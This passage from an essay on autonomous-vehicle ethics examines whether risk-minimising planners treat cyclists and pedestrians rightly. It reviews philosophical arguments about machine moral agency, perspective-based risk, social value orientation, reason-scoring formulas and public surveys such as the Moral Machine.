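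Such a test is harder to apply to a learned planner, which may respond to age or disability without having a category for either. Removing the label from the scene model wouldn't remove the influence of a person's height or way of walking. To find out whether a car treats people differently, testers need images labelled with the characteristics it isn't supposed to weigh. Li, Chen and colleagues had to add such labels before they could measure how many children the detectors missed.

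## The argument that minimising risk is not understanding who is affected

Better sensors and labels would give a planner more accurate figures for each person's risk. Some critics think a car with perfect figures would still lack something important, because it would lower the cyclist's risk in much the same way as it might lower its own energy use.

Written out as an argument, the criticism has three premises and a conclusion:

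1. Driving choices affect people's most important interests, including their lives.
2. Treating people rightly requires grasping that they are people with claims on others.
3. A planner handles only quantities, which people fixed beforehand or training produced.
4. Therefore a planner doesn't treat people rightly.

*Autonomous Vehicles and Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (Cunneen, Mullins and Murphy, 2019) reconstructs a similar argument from the work of the philosopher Patrick Lin. Its premises are that the road network is "laden with human values" and that automated cars will have to make decisions involving those values, even if their software only sorts objects by size and shape. A car without moral intelligence would then handle a moral situation as if it were an ordinary one, using "object metrics of size, mass, and speed".

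That phrase fits the Munich harm formula well. Cunneen and colleagues agree with Lin that cars can't sort what is on the road by its human value, but they object to his use of trolley problems, which philosophers designed to probe human moral thinking. They also warn against describing a car's decisions as if a person had made them.

### What the car might lack

Critics who say that a car doesn't understand people can mean several things. Suppose a woman is cycling behind her young son, and an automated car approaches them from behind.

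The car may lack information. If the woman blocks the sensors' view of the boy, the software has no entry for him and the planner can't account for him. A better sensor might solve this problem.

The car may also have the information but fail to interpret it. The software detects two cyclists and measures their positions accurately, but treats them as unrelated, so it doesn't predict that the woman will swerve or jump off her bicycle if the boy falls. A sharper lidar image wouldn't help, because the software lacks knowledge of how parents behave. The crash in Tempe was largely a failure of this kind, since the sensors detected Elaine Herzberg in good time.

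A third possibility is that the car interprets the scene correctly but can't care about the people in it or act for moral reasons. The software predicts that the woman will swerve, so the car stays well back. But the swerve affects the planner's choice only by raising the probability of a collision, and her fear for her son gives the planner no reason to act.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz makes this last complaint about algorithms in general. She calls them moral zombies, after the imaginary creature in philosophy that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing. She argues that nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without knowing what pain is like. An algorithm that feels nothing can at most have a list of values, each with a number for its importance, which is a fair description of a planner's weights.

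Philosophers have made two arguments against autonomous weapons. The first is that no set of rules can capture moral judgement, because a detail that matters in one situation may not matter in the next. The second is that a machine can't act for the right reasons, even when it does the right thing. Some supporters of these arguments hope they don't also count against driverless cars.

It is hard to exempt cars from this objection completely. Cars are built to carry people rather than attack them, but a planner's choice of how to pass a cyclist could also kill someone. If acting without moral reasons is wrong whenever lives are at stake, it is wrong here too. If it is instead a serious drawback that other benefits can outweigh, a car that prevented many deaths could be acceptable when a weapon was not.

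### Right treatment without understanding

Few people dispute the first premise, but opinions differ on how often it matters. Cunneen and colleagues describe a general view in the industry that moral dilemmas are too rare to justify the cost of building cars that can reason about them. Such dilemmas may be rare, but the premise also matters in routine driving, such as when a car passes a cyclist.

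The second premise is much easier to challenge. A driver who always leaves cyclists 1.5 metres because he is afraid of scratching his paint still gives them all the room they are entitled to. They might object to his character, but not to how he passed them. A railway barrier likewise protects people without understanding anything, and nobody feels wronged by it.

The driver's motive would matter more if his circumstances changed. In a fully insured rental car, he might squeeze past. Motives help us predict how people will behave in situations we haven't observed, and the same is true of a planner's objective. A planner trained on the NAVSIM score might give a cyclist plenty of room in most tests and still pass too close where the score's fault rule makes that the safer choice for the car. So even someone who cares only about results has a reason to ask why a car leaves a gap.

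Good results also depend on more than avoiding human failings. Advocates of automated driving often cite an American finding that human error is a critical reason for 94% of crashes. Cunneen and colleagues point out that this figure leaves out the driving that people do well. A car that never gets drunk or tired is safer only if it also matches sober, alert drivers at everything else, including guessing what a parent will do. Cunneen and colleagues were writing when comparisons relied on figures such as 1.5 million automated miles. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are much better evidence, at least for the places where its cars drive.

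Another reply to the second premise is that fairness can require ignoring facts about people. An examiner who marks papers identified only by number knows nothing about the students, which is partly why the marking is fair. The Munich designers left age out of the harm estimate for ethical reasons, and German law forbids weighing one life against another by personal characteristics. Reducing people to mass and speed can be a way of treating them as equals, but it can also ignore the greater danger to a frail person. It therefore matters whether the people who chose the inputs had good reasons for what they left out.

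Some philosophers think morality involves more than results and rules. On a view that goes back to Kant, it is a practice between people who can make demands on each other and answer for what they do. A cyclist who raises her hand to ask a driver to wait is making such a demand. A car can detect the hand and stop, but if it doesn't stop, it can't justify itself to her. This seems right, but it supports only the idea that someone should be able to answer her complaint, and that could be a person at the company.

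### Human drivers as the standard

Human drivers often don't think about what they owe other people either. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres in a second, so a driver who has to brake for a swerving cyclist has no time to think about what the cyclist is owed. Even on a quiet road, drivers pass cyclists by habit while talking or listening to the radio. If treating people rightly required understanding them at the moment of acting, human drivers would often fail to do it.

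But a driver's understanding also affects what they do before and after that moment. Drivers may have learned to leave room for cyclists because they could imagine cycling themselves. They slow down outside a school before any child appears, and they stop after a bump to find out whether someone is hurt. The Cruise car in San Francisco had no such general understanding to rely on when its software misidentified the type of collision.

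For *‘That’s just weird’*, Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025) interviewed 46 experts about automated cars deciding to kill people. Most of the experts develop or test such cars, and three work in regulation. Some thought cars lacked something essential, which one described as "gut feeling, emotion or empathy". Others said they would prefer the machine, some only if they could find out how it reached its decisions. One said programming cars for dilemmas would be good for society because it would make people spell out their principles.

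Another expert regretted that every automated car would respond identically, whereas human drivers decide differently. That variety can be dangerous for a cyclist on an ordinary road. Suppose half of human drivers leave a gap of 0.6 metres and half leave 1.4, while every automated car leaves 1 metre. If the cyclist's sideways position has the same 0.4-metre standard deviation as before, the chance of contact is about 0.6% for the automated cars. For the human drivers it is about 6.7% at the narrow gap and 0.02% at the wide one, an average of about 3.4%. That is more than five times the automated cars' figure, although the average gap is the same. Uniform behaviour can also be dangerous, because a badly chosen gap would affect every cyclist the fleet passes.

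The philosopher Hubert Etienne would leave ethical decisions to human drivers. In *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, as summarised by Rigley (2022), he argues that automated systems aren't moral agents, so the chain of moral responsibility breaks when they make such decisions. He adds that people reason and debate about ethics and have a right to their own opinions.

His proposal is hard to apply to a driverless taxi. A passenger reading in the back seat can't take over in the second before a crash, and there may be no passenger. In ordinary driving, the car would have to hand over control every time it met a cyclist. Leaving these decisions to people would therefore nearly rule out driverless cars, and Rigley reads Etienne as opposing their advance altogether.

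Rigley finds this part of his case less convincing. One of his arguments is that automated cars would change who dies rather than save more people, because the people they killed would not be those who would have died otherwise. But nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. If a change lowers everyone's risk of dying on the road, each person has a reason to want it, even though some of those who later die would have lived without it. The argument is stronger if automated cars lower the risk for passengers and raise it for cyclists.

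### Whether a planner handles only quantities

In one sense, the third premise is true of all software. A language model that writes a moving letter of condolence also works by multiplying numbers. A description of the human brain could mention only cells and electrical signals, and few people would conclude from it that humans can't understand each other. The premise supports the argument's conclusion only if a planner's numbers don't represent the right things, or don't affect its choices in the right way.

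Functional accounts of morality define a moral agent by what it can do, so it doesn't need to be conscious. The philosopher James Moor distinguished several levels of ethical agent. An implicit ethical agent, such as an aircraft alarm that sounds when the ground is too close, has values built into its design. An explicit ethical agent can identify morally relevant information and use it to decide what to do. A full ethical agent also has consciousness and free will, as human adults are usually thought to.

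A planner with a fixed minimum gap fits Moor's description of an implicit agent, because the designers did all the moral thinking. The Munich planner is closer to an explicit agent, because it compares the risks to different people and can take into account who created the danger. It still can't recognise morally relevant facts that its designers left out, such as whether a pedestrian is running for his life.

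In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) also take a functional view, treating a value as a preference for some states of the world that leads an agent to rank its options. Unlike a hammer, software that chooses between actions ranks its options, so they argue that it can contain values such as fairness or avoiding harm. They cite tests in text-based games, where artificial agents behaved more ethically when researchers gave them a model of morality or ethical instructions.

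On this definition, a planner with a term for the cyclist's risk contains a moral value, which is a good reply to anyone who says that technology is always neutral. But the definition is easy to meet. A planner that ranks trajectories by energy use has a preference of the same form, and nothing in that form marks the cyclist's safety as something the car owes her. Swoboda and Lauwaert show that software can have moral preferences, but not that it understands why anyone should have them.

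Language models make the third premise harder to defend. In 2026, a model can explain why a woman cycling behind a wobbling child may be frightened, and why a driver might wait even where passing is legal, without anyone writing a rule about mothers and sons. It deals with people's interests as well as their positions and speeds, which weakens the claim that software can't interpret a scene in human terms.

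A car benefits from an explanation only if the explanation influences its path. In tests of research models such as Alpamayo, changing the stated reasons often had little effect on where the car went. A car could therefore have a network that describes a cyclist's fear very well and a planner that doesn't use the description.

A tester could check this by changing a morally relevant fact without changing anyone's movements. In two versions of a simulated scene, the cyclist rides the same line at the same speed, but she looks back at the car anxiously in one and calmly in the other. If the car leaves more room for the anxious rider, even though its estimate of the collision probability hasn't changed, her fear has influenced its choice. If it leaves the same room, it may still be safe, but the test gives no grounds for saying that it took her fear into account.

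Passing such a test wouldn't satisfy everyone. In a thought experiment, the philosopher John Searle imagines himself in a closed room, answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating symbols. People outside think he understands Chinese, but he doesn't know a word of it. Someone persuaded by Searle would say that a language model can likewise discuss fear without understanding it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett took the more practical view that if we can best predict a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires, we are justified in treating it that way, whatever is going on inside.

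A road test can't settle this dispute, because a moral zombie by definition does everything that a caring driver would do. If a self-driving car is a moral zombie, a cyclist is as safe with it as with a caring driver. But its inability to care may still be a reason not to blame it or accept an apology from it, and to look for a person who can be held responsible for how it drives.

### Designers as the moral agents

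The argument assumes that the car itself treats people well or badly. Many philosophers and engineers say that its designers do, and that the car only carries out their choice. Amitai and Oren Etzioni argue that cars have no moral agency and that the word "autonomous" misleads people into thinking cars need it. They think people can make the ethical choices for these machines, much as people have always made their own. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids similarly stress that a group of people decides in advance how a car will respond in a crash, whereas a trolley problem has a single decision-maker.

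Sixteen of the experts Milford and colleagues interviewed also traced a car's fatal decisions to something outside the car, often the people who program it. "Decisions are not made by AI, they're made by the designers of the AI," one of them said. Another compared a car that kills someone to a lion, which people don't usually judge in ethical terms. The other 30 didn't raise the idea, but that doesn't mean they rejected it. The researchers recruited some participants through others, so readers can't use the numbers to estimate how common the view is in the industry.

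If the designers are the moral agents, they can treat people rightly through a planner that consists entirely of numbers. The second premise then applies to the designers. When they set a minimum gap or choose training data, they have to understand that cyclists have claims. A company that studies how close passes affect cyclists is better placed to meet this requirement than one that copies whatever drivers do. Designers also have to decide whose attitude to risk the car should follow, which is Thoma's moral proxy problem.

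Designers never meet the particular cyclist a car encounters, so they can only consider cyclists in general. Lawmakers are in the same position when they set a speed limit, and we don't usually say that a speed limit fails to respect people. But general rules work badly in situations that nobody thought of. No designer at Cruise seems to have planned for a pedestrian trapped under the car, so when one was, neither the car nor its designers grasped what she was going through.

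When a planner has learned its behaviour, it is also harder to say that the designers made the choice, because there may be nobody who decided how large a gap the car should leave. But the company still chose the training and the tests. Its position is similar to that of an employer who trains a delivery driver, except that the driver can also be held responsible.

Etienne's concern about a broken chain of responsibility is a version of what philosophers call a responsibility gap. Such a gap opens when a machine that nobody is controlling does harm that nobody intended or could have foreseen. Often nobody is controlling a fully driverless car, but the harm it does is foreseeable more often than it may seem. Anyone can foresee that children will run out near schools, even if no engineer can predict which child a car will hit or when. In most road crashes, then, somebody could have prepared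 for that kind of event, but it is hard to find out who in a large company should have done so.

Members of the public may blame the car itself. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 people in the United States to rate 26 entities, including artificial systems, animals and objects, on scales from 0 to 100. They measured moral agency by asking how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad result. Tesla's Full Self-Driving car scored 54.58, the highest of the 14 artificial systems and about the same as a chimpanzee, while an adult human scored 94.28.

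The same participants gave all the artificial systems low ratings for the ability to feel pleasure or pain. Although they had read that the Tesla drives "with human supervision", they were willing to hold it partly responsible without thinking that it felt much. Ladak and colleagues warn that attributing moral agency to a machine could shift responsibility away from its developers. If the Etzionis are right, a company that says "the car decided" encourages that mistake.

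Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, agree that treating cars as moral agents is misleading, but they don't think designers should rely on their own morals instead. They distinguish moral questions, about what I should do given that other people's interests matter in their own right, from political questions, about what we should do given our shared aims and the means we have. A passenger who is late faces a moral question when deciding whether to pay to switch off some of a car's safety features. Whether the law should allow anyone to do this is a political question, as is how every car's software should balance safety and speed.

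This puts the decision in a sensible place, since a planner's weights affect people who never chose the car, but it protects cyclists less than it might appear to. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues judge political decisions by how well they serve the ends that a community has chosen. If most voters drive and care more about short journeys than about cyclists' safety, a planner that passes close to cyclists could serve those ends well. A cyclist would still have what sounds very much like a moral complaint.

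### Public aversion to machines making moral decisions

Many people dislike machines making moral decisions. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) measured this dislike in a series of online experiments. In the driving experiment, about 240 people from the United States and Canada read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. Half read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car model, and half that a computer program would. They then rated whether this was appropriate, whether the driver or program should decide, and whether it should be forbidden from deciding.

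The table shows the average ratings for this experiment and three others of similar size. A score of 5 means the decision-maker is fully acceptable, and 1 means not acceptable at all.

| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death decisions in driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Drone strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

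Participants preferred the human every time. But the driving program scored highest of the four machines, only slightly below the midpoint of 3, so on average people were closer to undecided about it than firmly opposed. The question also concerned life and death in general, so the answers don't show what people think about a planner choosing how much room to leave a cyclist.

Bigman and Gray think people object partly because they believe machines can't fully think or feel. In the parole experiment, participants rated the computer's capacity for feelings at 1.20 out of 5 and the human committee's at 3.70. Differences in perceived thought and feeling statistically accounted for part of the gap in acceptability in that experiment, and for most of it in the surgery experiment. The public's objection resembles Véliz's philosophical argument.

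The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In the surgery and drone experiments, participants read that the computer was "totally lacking in emotional compassion" while the human had plenty, which may have prompted their answers. The parole experiment had no such wording and found an even larger gap, so the wording can't explain the whole effect. But when Bigman and Gray made a machine seem more capable of feeling, people didn't become more willing to let it decide. If a lack of feeling were the main reason for the aversion, that change should have reduced it.

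The aversion persisted when participants read that the machine's decision had turned out well, so fear of bad results doesn't fully explain it. It also depends on the machine's role. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, asked 302 Americans whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical results at a clothing company. On a scale from 0 (fully favouring the human) to 100 (fully favouring the AI), the average was 34.47 when the job was to decide what counted as acceptable treatment of workers, and 46.89 when it was to apply rules the company had already adopted.

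Of the people judging the rule-applying job, 35% mentioned that an AI has no selfish motives, compared with 18% of those judging the other role. Both averages were still below 50, so participants leaned towards the human in either role. If the result carries over from clothing to cars, people might more readily accept a car that keeps a legally fixed distance from cyclists than one that weighs a cyclist's risk against a passenger's time. Designers make the rules in both cases, but keeping a fixed distance looks more like obeying them.

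*Humans, machines, and double standards?*, a 2023 study of accident dilemmas, reports that earlier research on how people judge decisions after an accident had mixed results. Where researchers found a difference, people often judged humans' actions more leniently than machines', but this could depend on the kind of decision.

These results show what people find acceptable, not whether the argument against planners is sound. People can find something unacceptable because it is wrong or because it is new. Etienne makes a similar point about the Moral Machine survey, which collected nearly 40 million answers to trolley-style dilemmas. He writes that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge." That applies equally to surveys that support his own view that people should make these decisions.

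Bigman and Gray leave open whether people's fears of machines are justified, but note that even a misplaced aversion can shape behaviour and policy, as distrust of vaccines does. If automated cars turn out to be safer for everyone, people who refuse to use them will put themselves and others in more danger. But a cyclist's distrust is reasonable if the cars are safer only for passengers, even if she has no view on what makes something a moral agent.

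In one of the experiments, people were more willing to accept a machine that only advised the human making the final decision. A moving car can rarely wait for advice, and when it can, the human may be wrong, as Waymo's remote assistant was about the school bus in Austin.

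## Ways to include other people's risks, reasons and preferences

Designers can build other people's interests into a car's software before the car drives, but engineers have often paid little attention to them. In his doctoral dissertation, Sebastian Krügel (2024) points out that engineering papers call the automated car the "ego-vehicle" and all other vehicles "obstacles".

Researchers have tried estimating danger from each road user's position, setting how selfless the car should be, scoring its path by different people's reasons, and surveying the public. These methods address different versions of the complaint that a car doesn't understand people. The complaint can mean that the car lacks information about them, misinterprets what it detects, or can't care about them.

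### Risk from each road user's position

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, by Tolksdorf and three colleagues, argues that the risk of an encounter can differ between the people in it. They may face different injuries, and each may be more or less certain about what the other will do. The paper gives the example of a car that overtakes a slower one through its blind spot and cuts in ahead. The overtaking car may have plenty of room, but the people in the slower car, who didn't see it coming, may feel they have just avoided a crash.

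The planner in the paper therefore calculates two risks for each other road user. The risk to the automated car depends on how uncertain its prediction of the other person's path is. The risk to the other person depends on how uncertain that person is about where the car will go. The software estimates that person's uncertainty by treating the car's planned path as their best guess and putting a bell curve around it.

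The planner can then minimise one of three costs:

egoistic cost = average risk to the car from each of the other road users

altruistic cost = average risk to each of the other road users from the car

collective cost = (egoistic cost + altruistic cost) ÷ 2

It adds up these risks over the planning period and weighs them against staying on course and keeping its target speed. The collective cost counts every risk equally, much like the total-risk rule in the Munich planner, but with each risk estimated from a different position.

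In the passing scene, suppose the car plans to leave the cyclist 1 metre. Based on the car's information, the chance of contact is 0.6%, as calculated earlier. The cyclist knows her own line but hasn't looked round. If her uncertainty about the car's sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.6 metres, the chance of contact based on her information is 4.8%. With a harm of 0.16, her risk is about 0.008 instead of 0.001, and the car would have to leave 1.5 metres to reduce it to 0.001. If she has looked back and the standard deviation is only 0.3 metres, the chance of contact at 1 metre is about 0.04%, so there is little reason for the car to leave more room.

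Tolksdorf and colleagues tested the three costs in 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 T-junctions, 71 merges and 65 from recorded traffic on an American highway. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic cost and three times with each of the other two costs, setting the other road users' uncertainty about the car to low, moderate or high.

Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner increased the car's own risk cost by 7.45% to 8.71% and reduced the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.28%. The altruistic planner, which ignored the car's own risk, had the worst total risk cost. It put the car in much more danger than the collective planner did, but didn't consistently make other people much safer.

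In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left before another vehicle arrived, while the other two versions stopped to let it pass. In a merging scenario, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers had little uncertainty about the car, and slowed down to take a wider gap when they had more. The planner does the same calculation each time with a wider or narrower bell curve, although the paper calls this behaviour a form of self-reflection.

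The researchers set the other road users' uncertainty by hand, because models that predict it are still at an early stage. They gave everyone in a scenario the same level, so a driver watching the self-driving car and one looking the other way counted as equally uncertain. The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car.

A cyclist's expectations affect whether a car hits her only if she acts on them, for example by swerving when the car startles her. Nobody reacts in the simulation, so some of the 8% to 22% reduction may reflect less surprise rather than fewer or milder crashes. Less surprise is still worth having, because close passes frighten people and the Munich harm formula leaves out fear.

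The test also covered differences in injury less fully than differences in knowledge. The severity formula behaved very differently when the researchers switched to the other road user's position, so they only partly switched the speeds. The paper criticises the Munich planner for ignoring both kinds of difference. But the Munich harm formula already assigns most of the change in speed to the lighter road user, so the paper mainly adds an estimate of what other people know. It gives no separate results for cyclists or pedestrians.

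A planner like this could also penalise people for paying attention. A cyclist who looks over her shoulder becomes less uncertain about the car, so it may pass closer to her. A designer could prevent this by setting a fixed minimum gap and letting the planner widen it when a person is uncertain.

This method best addresses the complaint that cars misinterpret people, because the software represents the cyclist as having her own view of the road, which an ordinary list of positions and speeds leaves out. The method does much less to address the objection that a car can't care, because the cyclist's view affects the planner only through the width of a curve.

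### Social value orientation

Social psychologists have a more general way to describe how much someone values another person's interests. In a typical test, people divide money between themselves and a stranger, and the researcher expresses their choices as an angle, called their social value orientation. Schwarting and colleagues applied the idea to automated driving in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019). In its simplest form, for a car and one other road user, the formula is:

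value = (cos φ × own reward) + (sin φ × the other's reward)

At an angle φ of 0°, only the car's own reward counts. At 45° both rewards count equally, and at 90° only the other person's counts. A negative angle describes a competitive driver, who gains from the other person's loss. If the rewards consisted only of avoiding risk, 0°, 45° and 90° would correspond to the egoistic, collective and altruistic costs.

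Schwarting and colleagues used the angle largely to predict what human drivers would do. Their software estimates the angle that best explains a driver's movements, then models the encounter as a game in which each side chooses its best response to the other. If a driver slows down as the car tries to merge, the software estimates a larger angle and predicts that the driver will let the car in. The researchers applied the method to merging and to left turns across oncoming traffic.

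The designer still has to choose the automated car's own angle, which means little until the designer also puts time and injury on the same scale. In the passing scene, suppose that passing saves the passenger 20 seconds and adds 8 in a million to the cyclist's risk. If the designer values one unit of harm at ten years of travel time, the added risk equals a loss of about 42 minutes for the cyclist. The car then waits at any angle above about half a degree, so it waits even when her interests get very little weight. If the added risk is a thousand times smaller, her loss is about 2.5 seconds. The car then passes at any angle below about 83°, including 45°, which gives her interests and the passenger's equal weight.

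Knowing that a car drives at 45° would therefore tell the public very little about how it treats cyclists. The formula also covers only one other person, so the designer needs another rule for when the car has to divide danger between the cyclist and the oncoming driver.

Estimating other people's angles raises a different problem, because people can make the same movement for different reasons. A cyclist who moves towards the kerb when she hears an engine may be frightened rather than generous. If the software infers that she is cooperative, it will predict that she will make room next time and may plan a closer pass, which would give timid cyclists less room than assertive ones.

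Like perspective-based risk, this method mainly addresses interpretation. It can help a car predict whether someone will give way, which matters a lot when merging. But calling a car "altruistic" because of its angle doesn't make it understand people any better, since the angle only sets the ratio between two weights.

### Scoring trajectories by people's reasons

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed an account of meaningful human control that doesn't require a person to hold the steering wheel. It has two conditions: the system's behaviour must follow the relevant human reasons (tracking), and it must be possible to assign responsibility for that behaviour to someone suitably informed (tracing). A car could meet both conditions without understanding anyone's reasons, provided its behaviour changed when those reasons did.

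Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, turned the tracking condition into a formula that scores trajectories an existing planner has produced. Their test scenario comes from a real case in which a Tesla stayed behind a cyclist on a road where overtaking was illegal. In the simulation, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a road with a 30 km/h limit, a double solid line and no oncoming traffic.

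Three people have an interest in what the car does, and each has a score between 0 and 1 at every moment.

| Person | Reason | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | Obeying the lane rules | 1 on the correct side of the line, otherwise e^(−0.2 × metres over the line) |
| Driver | Saving time | 1 until the car has followed for too long, then e^(−0.2 × extra seconds) |
| Cyclist | Safety and comfort | e^(−0.2 × metres too close) × e^(−0.2 × extra seconds of close following) |

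For the cyclist, each factor is 1 when the car isn't too close or hasn't followed closely for too long. The software averages each person's score over the trajectory, then combines the averages:

total = B × (w₁ × policymaker + w₂ × driver + w₃ × cyclist)

The three weights add up to 1, and B is a balance function that lowers the total when the weights are unequal.

Suryana and colleagues compared staying behind the cyclist with passing at a small, medium or large gap. With equal weights, which gave the cyclist a third of the influence, the small-gap pass still scored highest and staying behind scored lowest.

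The formulas help explain this result. In an example with an invented comfort distance of 5 metres, the distance part of the cyclist's score rises only from 0.41 to 0.50 when the car passes her at 1.5 metres instead of half a metre. If that extra metre takes the car from one metre over the line to two, the policymaker's score falls from 0.82 to 0.67. With equal weights, this loss outweighs the cyclist's gain, so the wider pass scores lower while the car is beside her.

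Staying behind scores even lower on these formulas. If the car follows at 4 metres for ten seconds longer than the cyclist tolerates, her score is 0.82 × 0.14, or about 0.11. A pass at half a metre scores much higher on her formula. Suryana and colleagues cite a field test in which cyclists sped up and left less space at the side when a vehicle followed them for a long time, so the discomfort is real. But the researchers chose how to weigh a second of following against a metre of space, and they used the same constant, 0.2, for both.

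The cyclist's score also leaves out the car's speed and how badly a collision would injure her. A fast pass can score better than a slow one at the same distance, because the car spends less time near her. The policymaker's formula is lenient too, since driving two metres over a double solid line still scores 0.67. The paper acknowledges that the police, for example, may see crossing the line as simply a violation, not a matter of degree.

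The balance function is supposed to keep anyone from being ignored. As printed, it is

B = (1 − D ÷ N) × M

where D is the root-mean-square difference between the actual weights and the ideal ones, N is the square root of the sum of the squared ideal weights, and M is the smallest ratio of an actual weight to its ideal. Suppose the driver has a weight of 0.6, the other two have 0.2 each, and the ideal is one-third for everyone. D is then 0.189, N is 0.577 and M is 0.6, so B is about 0.40. The paper reports 0.487, which is the result if the division by N is left out.

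This discrepancy doesn't affect which trajectory is chosen, because B depends only on the weights and so multiplies all four trajectories' scores by the same number. If one person's weight is zero, however, B is zero and every trajectory scores zero, so the formula gives no reason to choose between them. The paper suggests that designers may sometimes need to adjust the balance function to get a different decision. With fixed weights, that would work only if the function also depended on the trajectory.

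The car makes the large-gap pass when the weight given to the cyclist is high enough, and stays behind when the weight given to the policymaker is. Small changes in the weights can switch it abruptly from one to the other. To protect the cyclist whatever the weights, a designer could make a minimum gap a constraint, which would rule out the small-gap pass before any scoring.

The method's main strength is that people can inspect it. Suryana and colleagues suggest that a regulator could score a car's planned path without seeing the company's source code, or infer which weights might have produced that path. A cyclists' organisation could use the same formulas to argue that half a metre should score far below 0.41.

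Reason scoring addresses the complaint about missing information more directly than the other two methods, because it gives comfort, delay and the law their own entries. It doesn't try to make the car care about people, but supporters of meaningful human control can reply that the people who set the scores and weights should do that. This reply is reasonable if those people consult the cyclist, but here the researchers wrote her reasons themselves.

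### The Moral Machine

Surveys are a more direct way to find out what people want. Krügel traces this approach to Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, who published six online surveys in 2016 about cars that could save pedestrians by sacrificing their passengers. The more pedestrians the sacrifice would save, the more participants approved of it. They approved less when they imagined themselves or a relative on board, and they were much less willing to buy such a car. The researchers called this the social dilemma of autonomous vehicles, because people wanted others to use cars that they wouldn't choose for themselves.

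Awad and colleagues followed this in 2018 with the Moral Machine, a website open to anyone. It showed visitors pictures of unavoidable crashes in sets of 13. For each crash, the visitor decided whether the car should carry on or swerve, and so who would die. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age and sex, whether they were human or animal, and whether they were in the car or on foot. The site collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

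Worldwide, people showed strong preferences for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and younger people over older ones. The countries fell into three groups, called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for saving younger people was weaker in the Eastern group and stronger in the Southern group. The Southern group also had a fairly weak preference for saving humans over animals.

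The forty million answers aren't a representative sample, because the visitors were volunteers and each could answer as many times as they liked. More visitors wouldn't correct for the kind of person who visits. Even a representative sample would leave other problems. German law forbids a car's accident-avoidance system to apply one of the three strongest preferences, for sparing the young. Lundgren objects more generally that the preferences a survey records can be unethical, for example racist. Nyholm objects that a survey counts choices, while ethics also requires examining the arguments for and against them.

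Other critics doubt that people's answers would last or apply to real roads. Most participants have little experience of automated cars and may change their minds once they have some. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich adds that the dilemmas require an unavoidable crash in which the car still has enough control to determine who is harmed, and that these two conditions rarely occur together.

Like other trolley cases, the Moral Machine left out uncertainty, so people's answers don't indicate how much extra risk to a cyclist would justify saving a passenger 20 seconds.

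### Surveys about everyday risk

Some critics suspected that people would judge situations with risky outcomes completely differently from ones with certain outcomes. In *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) considered the related question of whether cars should minimise the probability of an accident or balance it against severity.

Krügel and Uhl surveyed 1,011 people in the United States. In the standard trolley problem, 92% would sacrifice one person to save five. When the five had a 1% chance of escaping, 91% still would. The share fell gradually as that chance rose. Participants split about evenly, with 49% willing to sacrifice the one, when the chance was 80%, which is where both choices lead to one expected death.

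Another part of the study replaced the trolley with an empty self-driving car passing roadworks, with one worker on one side and five on the other. If the car passed on the single worker's side, the chance of an accident was always 1%. If it passed on the other side, the chance was 1%, 0.8%, 0.5% or 0.2%. When the chances were equal, 90% of participants put the single worker at risk. That share fell as the risk to the five fell, much as in the trolley version.

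These results count against the idea that adding risk suddenly changes people's moral judgement, at least in simple scenes. But an even split can hide opposite attitudes. At 0.2%, someone who only wanted fewer accidents would steer towards the five workers, while someone who most wanted to rule out five deaths, like the cautious driver in Thoma's lane example, would steer towards the one.

The later German survey gave its 1,807 participants finer choices about where to position a car between two other road users. They could move the car in 99 small steps, and bars on the screen showed how the chance of hitting each neighbour changed. Krügel and Uhl used 29 versions of the scene, and each person saw only one. Participants who imagined being in the automated car still gave more room to the vehicle with more people in it, although this increased their own risk. In a follow-up to check whether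 people had understood that, 99 of 108 participants correctly answered that the middle was safest for the car.

The results for cyclists are less reassuring. With one cyclist on the right and one person in the car on the left, participants gave the cyclist slightly more room, but the difference could have been due to chance. As the number of people in the car on the left rose, participants moved closer to the cyclist, just as they moved closer to a car with a single occupant. A cyclist's lack of protection would affect the outcome on a real road, but it did not in the survey, which treated every collision as fatal.

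The automated car was always empty in the cyclist scenes, so participants never had to weigh their own safety against a cyclist's, and they never had to give up any time. The survey therefore measured how people would divide risk at a fixed pace, and it can't be used to set how much delay a planner should accept for a given reduction in risk.

*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) extended the research to almost 11,000 people in eight culturally diverse countries. In every country, the vast majority considered how severe an accident would be, rather than simply minimising its probability. The balance between severity and probability hardly differed between countries. The social dilemma disappeared in all eight, and cyclists did not receive extra protection in any of them beyond what their greater vulnerability justified.

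Krügel and Uhl conclude that countries could agree more easily about everyday risk than about whom a car should hit. This is encouraging for regulators who want common rules, but part of the agreement may come from the questions asked. In the Moral Machine, people chose by age and sex, which give cultures more to disagree about, whereas the eight-country results concern probability, severity and the type of road user. Even in the Moral Machine, a preference for saving more lives was strong worldwide.

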